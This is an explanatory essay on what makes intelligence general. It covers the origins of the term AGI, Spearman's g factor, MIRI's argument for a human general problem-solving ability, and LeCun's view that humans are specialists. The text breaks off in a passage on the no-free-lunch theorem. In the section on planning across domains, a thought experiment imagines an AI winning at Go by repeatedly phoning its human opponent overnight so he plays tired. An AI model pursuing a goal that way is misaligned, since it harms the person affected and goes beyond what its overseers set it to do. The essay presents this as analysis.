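# General and narrow intelligence: what makes human ability general, and whether it matters for forecasting AI

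## What "narrow" and "general" mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in a wide variety of domains, including ones that nothing prepared the learner for. Humans are the usual example, because they build spacecraft and do physics even though natural selection cannot have favoured a talent for orbital mechanics among their hunter-gatherer ancestors. A narrow system is competent at one task or a few closely related ones, and it cannot learn others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it.

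Chess programs are a familiar example of narrow systems. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and today a program on an ordinary phone can beat any human player. The same program cannot play draughts. A club player who loses to it every time can cook dinner, learn enough law to contest a parking fine, and repair an unfamiliar make of bicycle.

The cause of this difference is a question for psychology and anthropology as much as for computer science, and it matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). If human ability rests on one central capacity, a machine that acquired it might become good at many things at about the same time. If human ability rests on many separate abilities, engineers may have to supply them one by one.

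### How the words came into use

Early AI researchers aimed at generality but had no special word for it. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation could not yet be applied, the program made meeting the necessary conditions a subgoal. It used the same procedure for a proof in logic and for a puzzle with pegs and discs. But a programmer first had to describe each problem in terms of objects, differences and permitted operations, and the method worked only on small, well-defined cases. Expectations still stayed high. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific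 American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

The field's best-known successes were programs that did one thing. By the 1990s, a researcher who talked about building real thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase", as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Those who still wanted to build such machines needed a name for their aim. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil called it "strong AI" and its opposite "narrow AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he was dissatisfied with "strong AI" because its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd description of Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

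The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) seems to have first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that fully automated arms production would make a military stand-off between rival powers unstable. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He added that these systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious.

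Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel accepted it without great enthusiasm and spread the term through the book and later conferences. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

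The name divided AI researchers, and they remember it differently. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it was an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, called it "a pejorative" that sorted her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims. She also pointed out that much of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field.

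### Breadth, level, learning and likeness

Gubrud's definition combines several requirements, which later definitions weight differently. Breadth is the range of a system's abilities, learning is its capacity to acquire new ones, and level is how well it performs. Human likeness is whether it works the way a person does. These properties go together in people, so ordinary speech has little reason to separate them, but a machine can have some without the others.

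Breadth and level are the easiest pair to tell apart. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but does only arithmetic, so it is superhuman and narrow. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, could attempt a translation, a summary, a poem or a trivia question, but they did most of these badly. Musser uses both examples to argue that level is independent of generality. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* puts Deep Blue in the same category as the calculator, along with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Each outperforms people in a single domain.

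Breadth is hard to measure because someone has to decide what counts as one domain. Chess might be a single task or a family of thousands (openings, endgames, blitz, problem-solving), and a calculator looks broader if every sum counts as a new problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade AI systems by level, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and to mark each one separately as narrow or general. As Scientific American notes, the proposal did not state which tasks to use or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. Choosing the tasks is partly a value judgement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. A definition built on paid work leaves out whatever people do unpaid, and one confined to mental tasks leaves out making coffee in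 a stranger's kitchen, the test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. The paper's argument shows that no list of tasks is neutral, but not that all lists are equally arbitrary. A calculator is narrow on any list that anyone has seriously proposed.

The difference between learning an ability and already having it causes more trouble. General intelligence, as defined above, is the ability to learn, so an encyclopaedia lacks it despite covering nearly every subject. A newborn child has it because she will learn a language, a trade and the rules of several games, though she can do almost nothing yet. A test measures mainly what the test-taker can already do. Among people, that is a fair guide to what they could learn, since they have roughly similar lifespans and memories. It is a much poorer guide for a machine trained on a large part of the written record. Mitchell objects to giving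 language models the bar exam because a high score could come from either flexible learning or repeating training data.

Human history also shows that the two are distinct. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan pointed out to Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. Nobody thinks children's brains have changed much in that time, but people have accumulated more knowledge, and schools have shifted from teaching how to grow food to teaching computation.

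Some disagreements about whether AGI exists arise from this distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language models became general when they mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first; it would be more compact than a person, read less and learn better. Agüera y Arcas is describing breadth and Bach is describing efficiency of learning, so they could both be right about the same model.

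Definitions of AGI drop human likeness more often than any other property. Gubrud dropped it in 1997, and so did the DeepMind researchers when they chose to grade what a system can do rather than how it does it. People still bring it in informally when they use "AGI" to ask whether a machine is conscious or, in Agüera y Arcas's words, whether it has a soul. Human likeness matters to forecasting because one ability is often a sign of another in people. Someone who can prove theorems, for example, can almost certainly fold a shirt. This is a poor guide to machines because much of what people find easy is hard for machines and vice versa, an observation from 1988 known as Moravec's paradox. Machines therefore have uneven abilities, far above human level in some tasks and below it in others, and an observer who infers a machine's other abilities from the ones already seen, as one would with a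 person, will often be wrong.

Human-level AI is AI that matches human performance over a stated range of tasks. A machine can be general without being human-level, since it might learn almost anything but learn it slowly and badly. AGI is a machine with general intelligence, but definitions differ on how broad, how able and how autonomous it must be. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires high performance across a wide range of tasks but doesn't mention learning. Calling a system AGI tells us little without a definition. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that when the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a test.

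Universal intelligence is the theoretical ideal of performing well across all computable environments. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it mathematically. No finite system attains it. For example, a simple machine programmed with a safe's combination is better at opening that safe than the most skilled locksmith, and there are endlessly many such safes. Goertzel, discussing his own term, concedes that every real system has limits, though some are more general than others.

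The concession answers part of a well-known objection. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and no single kind of intelligence can do everything. Her reasoning counts against a universal intelligence, but not against the comparative claim that people can learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees can. The comparison does not answer her further argument that abilities can compete. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. If such trade-offs are common, even a wide range of abilities may not come from one source.

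### The g factor

Psychologists had been writing about "general intelligence" for most of a century before anyone spoke of AGI, and they meant something different by it. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the discrimination of musical pitch. All the correlations were positive, so children who did well in one tended to do well in the others, even where the subjects had little obvious in common. Later researchers have found the same tendency across many other tests, and the g factor is the statistical factor that summarises it.

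In Spearman's model a child's score on test *i* is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that test:

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × g + s*ᵢ*

The number λ*ᵢ*, the test's "loading", measures how closely the test follows g. If all scores have the same spread and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Spearman's figures fit this fairly well. English had a loading of 0.80 and pitch discrimination 0.67, which predicts a correlation of 0.54, the value he reported. For French (0.88) and English, the model predicts 0.71, and he reported 0.67.

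The correlation of 0.67 between English and French marks means that English marks account for about 45% of the variance in French marks, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation. Popular accounts sometimes misread the figure as 67% of the variance. In modern test batteries, g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences among people on a given test.

These correlations don't establish that g corresponds to anything in the head. Soon after Spearman published, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a general ability. Suppose that the mind consists of many small independent units and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests that each use half the units will share, on average, half of the units they use, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. More generally, if one test uses a fraction *p* of the units and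 another a fraction *q*, the expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*. That is again a product of two numbers, one for each test, so the table of correlations looks just as it would if a single factor were at work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the wider point that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out other causes of the same pattern. One can still use g to summarize test results without treating it as a mechanism, but the summary is incomplete, because later researchers found groups of tests that correlate more strongly with one another than a single factor allows.

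The g factor describes differences among people, whereas the contrast between the club player and the chess program, or between people and chimpanzees, concerns something that nearly all people share. The name AGI is therefore misleading in its echo of the g factor, which Goertzel counted among its attractions. A population of human clones with identical upbringings and identical test scores would have no g factor, because there would be no differences to summarise, but the clones could still learn algebra, sailing and tax law. Conversely, a researcher might find a g factor among chimpanzees, with some better than others at every task in the battery, but this would not show that any of them could learn algebra. A strong g factor among people is at most weak evidence that one capacity underlies human achievement, and Thomson's model makes it weaker still. The main evidence has to come from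 comparing species, from studying how human abilities are organised, and from the history of what people have learned to do.

### Four accounts and four disputes

Researchers have drawn four kinds of conclusion from that evidence. Some hold that humans have a general problem-solving ability, much stronger than that of other animals, which they can apply to spacecraft as readily as to spears. Others think humans have a bundle of specialized abilities, for language, social life, handling objects and so on, which together cover enough problems to look like a single ability. A third group attributes human achievements to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. On this account, a human working alone is not especially capable, and spacecraft are possible because many people built on earlier people's work.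 A fourth group holds that generality is a matter of degree, so it makes more sense to ask how general a mind is, and over what range of problems, than whether it is general. These accounts can be combined. For example, someone may think that human ability comes mostly from culture, but that cumulative culture requires unusually flexible learners.

Supporters of these views tend to disagree about AI on four points. The first is whether progress on narrow systems leads to general ones or only to more narrow systems. The second is whether current models, which have great breadth but uneven abilities, are already general. The third is how suddenly machines would become general. If a single missing ingredient separates people from other animals, a machine might cross the same gap in a discontinuity, a jump much larger than the preceding trend would predict, whereas an accumulation of skills or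 culture suggests a more gradual rise. The fourth is how much the chosen definition changes a forecast date, since two forecasters can agree about every future machine and still give different years for AGI.

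## The case that humans have a general problem-solving ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that humans have a general problem-solving ability. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their case starts from how much people have learned to do. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can descend miles below the surface of the sea. The falcon would drown and the whale would not survive a flight, but people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales in metal vehicles they designed themselves.

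In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have mastered flight, deep diving, algebra, space travel and a great many other things.
2. Natural selection favoured none of these abilities, because no early human had to fly, solve equations or leave the planet.
3. People therefore do not have a separate evolved instinct for each of them.
4. Some shared ability, which evolved for other reasons, must explain how people came to master them all.

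Animals that build things illustrate what the third step excludes. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Nobody could have an instinct for honeycomb dams, and cars and algebra are too recent for people to have evolved to suit them.

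Much of the case for a general ability rests on comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have no algebra, aircraft or metalworking. If every human skill had its own evolved cause, natural selection would have had to produce thousands of them in the few million years since the two lineages split, many for tasks that did not exist until the last century. A single ability behind all these skills would have needed to evolve only once, and natural selection could have favored it because it helped people make spears or outwit their rivals.

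Human intelligence evolved on the African savanna, but it also works on the Moon. Yudkowsky explains why in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which responds to an AI researcher's argument that human intelligence is specialised for human life. The Moon looks nothing like the savanna, but the two places share deep regularities. In both, the past is a guide to the future, so an electron will have the same charge today as it had yesterday. A person in a universe without such regularities would be helpless. The ability Yudkowsky describes is therefore general only across worlds with some order, though that is still a very wide range.

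### Why science and tool-making matter most

Breadth alone is weak evidence for a general ability. A dog can learn to herd sheep, find truffles and ride a skateboard because a trainer can reward it for each small step. Science and complex toolmaking are harder to explain this way because they require some understanding of cause and effect in advance. Even a spear-maker has to see that a loose binding will let the point slip. Engineers planning the first Moon landing had to predict how a spacecraft would behave before anyone had built it or visited the Moon, because they could not crash thousands of rockets to find a design that worked.

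Yudkowsky's example of a modern air conditioner shows how much such predictions depend on causal knowledge. Someone shown the design in 1517 would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, even with every part in plain view. The machine works because gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, which nobody knew in 1517. Someone who does know this can design new kinds of cooling machines.

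Rob Bensinger, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) although they evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" to do either. He thinks natural selection gave people at most a few rudiments of these skills, such as the ability to tell four objects from five at a glance. He finds it striking that the same evolved abilities made all the sciences possible at once.

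Bensinger also explains why science demands more than a game does. The Go program AlphaGo considers sequences of board positions, which a computer can represent completely. The physical world can't be represented completely, so a scientist has to choose a level of detail. An engineer designing a heat shield may think about gas molecules when estimating its temperature, treat it as a solid slab when estimating its weight, and ignore the colour of the paint throughout. Making such choices well is a separate skill. Bensinger argues that because the problems vary so much, the rules of thumb for directing attention have to be general too, whereas rules of thumb about Go are enough for a Go program.

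One weakness of the argument from science is that modern science is about four centuries old, while people with much the same brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years without it. MIRI's partial answer is that a person can have the mental machinery for physics without the knowledge, just as many clever people today cannot solve physics problems. The distinction is fair, but it means that the machinery alone was not enough to build spacecraft and that something else had to change first.

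### What sailing and smithing have in common

If one ability explains success at many tasks, the tasks must have something in common, at least in the mental work they require. Often they do not appear to. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To him, a ship's captain and a smith do quite different work, and most knowledge of ships is useless at an anvil. Learning to fight with a spear does not teach anyone to fight with a sword and shield. The Greek might reasonably conclude that each trade needs its own talent.

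These skills also appear to overlap in the brain functions they use. The captain, the smith and both fighters must all move accurately and correct errors as they go, which neuroscientists associate with the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. They all also build long actions out of shorter ones that they have practised. A smith making a blade heats, hammers and quenches it, and each stage consists of smaller movements. One hypothesis is that organising actions in these layers is one function of the cerebral cortex. If humans have a larger or better cortex and cerebellum than chimpanzees, they could be better at all these trades, even though natural selection never favoured smithing. Yudkowsky says that his example is heavily simplified. Learning to build ships also takes the motivation to practise for years, and humans differ from chimpanzees in much besides the size of two brain regions.

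Yudkowsky also concludes that people should already think tasks have more in common than they seem to. The differences between a ship and an anvil are easy to see, but nobody can see what the two kinds of work share without a theory of how the brain does them. Learning some neuroscience would have moved the Greek towards belief in a shared ability. Present-day researchers don't know how the brain learns so many things either, so presumably they have yet to discover some of the common elements. Under probability theory, a person who expects new evidence to move her beliefs in a particular direction, on average, should move them now.

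This reasoning assumes that future discoveries will mostly reveal common elements. Some will, but neuroscientists have also found specialisations that nobody would have guessed from watching people at work, such as a patch of cortex that responds mainly to faces. Anyone who expects more discoveries of that kind could use the same rule of probability to reach the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky also suspects that people believe in separate talents because they notice how they differ from one another and overlook what all humans share. He warns that arguing about people's psychology yields no data about the brain, so other evidence must show that the belief is mistaken before this suggestion can explain the mistake.

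Some pairs of tasks have much more in common than others. A person who can drive a blue car can drive a red one without further practice, because the roads, the pedals and the other traffic are the same. Playing noughts and crosses has very little in common with recognising cats in photographs. Most cases that matter are somewhere between these two, and an argument from human versatility in general cannot establish how much the tasks in any of them have in common.

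### Learning a map

Yudkowsky and Soares also judge generality by how much a mind learns rather than how much it knows. They illustrate the difference with two women who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns for each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her usual routes, because Beth has to spend time planning each trip. But Beth can find her way to new places, where Alice would be lost, and can avoid rush-hour traffic. What Beth has learned would also help her lay out the streets of another town.

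MIRI's reply to Chollet includes a mathematical example that makes the same point. Suppose that someone has to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. One method is always to give heads a 73% chance. This is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and terrible for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Another method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts without any opinion about the bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives this chance of heads on the next toss:

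P(heads) = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives one half before the first toss, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. It gets close to the right answer for the 73% coin within a couple of hundred tosses, and it works equally well for the 7% coin. The rule can learn about any coin, although it starts with less knowledge about one particular coin than the fixed guess does.

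Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, so it can't learn patterns in their order. If the tosses keep repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, the rule ends up giving heads a one-third chance on every toss. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts each toss correctly. Yudkowsky takes this to show that some learners are plainly more general than others. The example also shows that a general method can be very short, though the method behind human learning may not be, since spotting arbitrary patterns is much harder than counting.

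### Planning across domains

Yudkowsky thinks this widely useful human ability consists of learning how things work in many different domains and making plans that involve several of them. He explains the idea with a thought experiment about AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Someone could beat Lee by playing better moves, or by telephoning him repeatedly the night before so that he arrives tired and plays badly. To think of the second plan, a machine would need to learn that its opponent is a person, that people play worse after a bad night, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. These facts belong to different subjects, and the plan fails if the machine lacks any of them.

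AlphaGo could never have arrived at this plan, however strong a player it became. Its programmers gave it a way to represent board positions and the legal moves between them, but not a telephone, a night's sleep or Lee himself. More training would have improved its judgement of positions without widening the range of things it could consider. But the result of the game also depended on Lee's sleep, his professional pride, the car that brought him to the match and the computers that ran the program. A planner that could learn about all of these would have far more ways to influence the result, including some that the people who set it the task would not want.

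The example also helps explain why MIRI considers the sciences more powerful together than the sum of their separate effects. Knowledge of one domain becomes more useful when a planner can combine it with knowledge of others. A chemist who also understands engines can look for a better fuel, and a discovery in one field can open up several more.

This account of general ability, which puts planning at its core, could be wrong even if the numbered argument is right and humans do share a powerful general ability. Many useful techniques came from people who copied their elders and made small changes, with no plan and no correct idea of why the techniques worked.

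### How far the argument reaches

The first step concerns people collectively. No single person has mastered flight, deep diving, algebra and space travel, and nobody who worked on a Moon rocket could have built it alone. The shared ability might therefore depend as much on groups, books and institutions as on individual brains. In the essay that Yudkowsky was answering, Chollet argues that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, and that children who grow up without human culture never develop it.

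Yudkowsky replies that dependence on an environment shows little about what the brain contributes. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop properly without light, but it is still a specialised organ, which came to rely on light because nearly every child grows up with it. Human brains may have come to rely on the company of other people in the same way. This is a good answer to the view that the brain is a blank slate, but it does not show how much of an adult's ability comes from the brain and how much from other people, and MIRI does not claim in its reply that it does.

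Two of Yudkowsky's other examples are less convincing on this point. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an internet forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky infers that human minds combine inefficiently, which seems right for people trying to agree on a move. But Kasparov had grown up studying other people's games, so his win doesn't show an isolated brain beating a culture. In the other example, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days, learning only from games against itself. This shows that one system can rediscover what a culture took centuries to accumulate, at least in a game with exact rules and a clear result, but Yudkowsky himself says that no human could have done it.

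He left the matter open in his own research agenda. In *New report*, the post that introduced his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he listed as a separate topic how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from humans being individually smarter, and how much from a one-time change in the course of human evolution. The ability to accumulate knowledge over generations is an obvious candidate for such a change. At least some of the difference must lie in individuals, because a chimpanzee with access to a library still can't learn physics. But that individual difference could be a special talent for learning from others, and experiments with apes and children test that possibility more directly than the history of spaceflight can.

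The second and third steps are sound, but they rule out less than they may seem to. Early humans had no use for algebra, but they had to compare quantities, find their way home, judge where a thrown stone would land and guess what a rival would do. People who do algebra may be using several of these older abilities for a new purpose. Yudkowsky thinks something similar about programming. In his view, people program badly because they have to adapt brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing.

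A few specialised abilities could also cover many tasks. Ten abilities, used alone or together, allow 1,023 combinations, each of which might suit a different task. Every ability would then help with many tasks, though none would be general by itself. Godfrey Thomson explained the g factor in much the same way, proposing that different tests draw on many small units.

In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares considers a rival view, versions of which he credits to the economist Robin Hanson, that people have a collection of special-purpose modules and no general ability for a machine to acquire. Soares finds this implausible because people so readily master subjects that were foreign to their ancestors. That is a strong objection to a separate module for each subject, but not to a set of modules that people can recombine. He also grants that general intelligence "presumably comprises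 a number of different cognitive faculties" and the interactions between them. This narrows the disagreement to whether anything in the brain can select and combine the faculties to suit an entirely new problem. If something can, it could reasonably be called the general ability, even if it is useless without the other faculties.

Some evolutionary psychologists doubt that natural selection would have produced a general problem-solving ability. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that general mechanisms "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude", because a specialised mechanism will do better at any problem that keeps recurring. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* accepts that specialised mechanisms are best for recurring problems but argues that general ones are powerful tools for problems that did not recur. An instinct can work only if the same signs have called for the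 same response over many generations, so a group that walked into an unfamiliar valley during an unusual drought could not rely on one. This argument makes it plausible that a general ability evolved but does not show that one did.

Other animals offer some evidence. According to *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of animal research, recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in both, although researchers still have to check, especially in primates, that the statistical factor they measure reflects it. If these animals have it, human generality evolved from an earlier form of it, and humans differ from chimpanzees in how much they have. The review also distinguishes specialised skills that develop automatically with fixed content from those that are learned and become automatic with practice, such as reading. So a skill that is fast and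 effortless in adults may still come from general learning.

Soares goes further and argues that whatever sets humans apart cannot be extremely complicated. The genus *Homo* separated from its relatives about 2.8 million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards, so most of the components must already have existed in the ancestors that humans share with chimpanzees. Dolphins are also fairly intelligent, and he thinks this pushes the origin of the components back to the mouse-sized ancestor of dolphins and humans. This inference limits how much evolution added later, but not how complicated the whole is, since the whole includes the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution in seeing, moving and remembering. Soares also expects engineers to be able to reproduce a mouse's abilities, but he bases that on progress in AI, which is separate evidence. Even 2.8 million years is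 more than 100,000 generations at 25 years each, enough for many small changes.

### What the proponents concede

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind as more general if it can predict and influence a wider range of environments. This is not a formal theory, and they admit that they cannot measure environments or challenges in a way that would turn it into a definition. They are confident that humans are more general than fruit flies, but they have no method for calculating how much more, or for ranking two machines with different strengths.

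They also concede that human generality is imperfect, citing chess as their example. Arbital adds that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is by any objective measure the simpler task. We would expect this if people have specialised help with walking but have to do calculus with whatever else is available. It suggests that the general ability is fairly weak by itself, and that much of what people do well relies on help from older, narrower abilities.

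The most awkward concession is that some tasks turn out not to need general intelligence. A short program can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Some people seriously predicted that only a general intelligence would play Go better than the best humans, and AlphaGo proved them wrong. MIRI allows that a narrow system might in principle perform open-heart surgery in an ordinary, untidy operating theatre, or match the best scientists in a single field, though Bensinger strongly expects general reasoners to be able to do these things first. If a narrow system could do these things, no single achievement would prove that whoever managed it has a general ability. The evidence for general ability is the number of unrelated things that the same kind of mind can learn, and its strength depends on how unrelated they really are.

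## The case that humans are specialists

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks the variety of human abilities is partly an illusion, because flight, algebra and metalworking are all problems that humans can think of. In a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*), he dismissed the concept of general intelligence as "complete BS". He said people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many problems they cannot imagine. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) gives the usual objection that people can fail at such problems and still be generalists, especially compared with a calculator.

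Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that natural selection made people good at what survival demanded and left them poor at much else, and that people overlook this because they cannot see their own blind spots. In their view, humans are specialised creatures who can still learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's position than LeCun's language on the podcast would suggest.

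### Chess and Moravec's paradox

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Programs play far better, and writing such a program is no longer particularly difficult. The researchers conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest. LeCun's explanation is that people have too little memory to follow the huge number of branching lines of play needed to choose a move well. He has since said that people are also weak at route planning and solving equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

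LeCun and his co-authors connect these weaknesses with Moravec's paradox, the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. The usual explanation is that evolution prepared people for some tasks and not others. Crossing a rocky stream takes an enormous amount of computation, but people don't notice the effort because evolution refined the necessary machinery over hundreds of millions of years. People have no comparable machinery for long division. How hard a task feels therefore reflects how well evolution equipped people for it more than how much computation it needs.

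Hans Moravec, the roboticist after whom the paradox is named, later compared human competence to a landscape, in a 1998 passage quoted in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021). Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the peaks. The improvement of computers is like a flood slowly rising over this landscape. Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

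The paradox is good evidence that people have specialised abilities for some tasks, but not that they lack a general ability. If they also have a weak general ability, they should be able to learn chess but play it worse than a machine built for it, which is what happens.

The Carlsen example is also about level of skill more than range of abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying that people cannot adapt to many tasks "at a high level". But if the best available machine sets that level, people become less general every time somebody improves a chess program, even though they haven't changed.

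### Tasks that people may be unable to learn

A task that people could not learn at all would be better evidence. LeCun proposed one in 2019, which Yampolskiy also quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points in the scene. Suppose a surgeon cut a newborn's optic nerve and inserted a device that connected the fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people. The visual part of the brain has mostly local connections, so it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points.

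This plausible thought experiment shows that human vision depends on a built-in assumption. Although the specialised organ would fail, people could get round the failure by reasoning about it. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an engineer with recordings from the fibres could work out which ones belonged side by side and build a second device to put their signals back in order.

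Some of the other examples come from experiments. People are fairly good at solving the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points on a map, by eye. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, François Chollet reports that they do much worse when asked for the longest route, and worse than a very simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. Only the goal differs between the two tasks, so the drop in performance probably reflects how well human perception happens to fit the first. Chollet adds that people are practically unable to handle spaces of four or more dimensions, and that they do badly at tasks that need a large working memory, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers.

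Yampolskiy's own list is of things that narrow AI systems have done, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He thinks that people without computers could not learn to do these even badly. He may be right, but he shows only that machines have succeeded and gives no evidence that people have tried and failed. People have learned some odd perceptual skills through long practice with feedback. Professional chick sexers, for example, can tell the sex of day-old chicks by differences that most people cannot see.

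People can understand chess, longest routes and scrambled nerves, so these examples cannot support LeCun's further claim about problems that nobody can conceive. The mathematician Richard Hamming argued that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are odours that dogs can smell but people cannot, and wavelengths of light that people cannot see. This seems quite possible, since a dog cannot understand calculus and does not know that it exists. But people discovered ultraviolet light without being able to see it and built instruments to detect it, which suggests that they can investigate some things they cannot sense, though nobody knows how many problems they can neither sense nor investigate.

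### The charge of circularity

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, use tools, reason abstractly and do many other things. The other is that humans can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. They consider both circular, because people first define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it.

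The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who defines general intelligence as whatever humans have and then concludes that humans are generally intelligent. That does not stop us from using humans as a measure. For many years the metre was defined as the length of a particular metal bar near Paris. The bar was one metre long by definition, but people could still use it to find out that one road was longer than another. The charge also fails against a definition that leaves humans out, such as the ability to learn in many domains that nothing prepared the learner for. Under that definition, humans could turn out not to have much general intelligence.

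LeCun and his co-authors then test the best-known definitions of AGI against three requirements. A definition must be feasible, meaning that something could satisfy it. It must also be internally consistent and allow people to measure progress.

- They reject as inconsistent any definition that calls a limited range of tasks "general". This covers the proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to match a well-educated adult, and the description of AGI by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. It also covers Chollet's definition, although Chollet says himself that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".
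- They reject as infeasible Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and the DeepMind proposal of 2023, because no system with finite resources could perform well at so many tasks.
- OpenAI's definition fails as unmeasurable, because the list of economically valuable work to test keeps growing. Elsewhere in the same table it fails as inconsistent too.

Most of the verdicts of inconsistency depend on reading "general" as "unlimited", which ordinary English doesn't require. A general hospital, for example, still sends some patients elsewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that the belief in human generality has led researchers to aim too low, at imitating people. That is a sensible warning about choosing research goals, but it adds no evidence about what people can learn.

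### The no-free-lunch theorem

The claim of infeasibility rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which every learning or search method performs equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. For problems with yes-or-no answers, every learner gets exactly half the unseen cases right on average.

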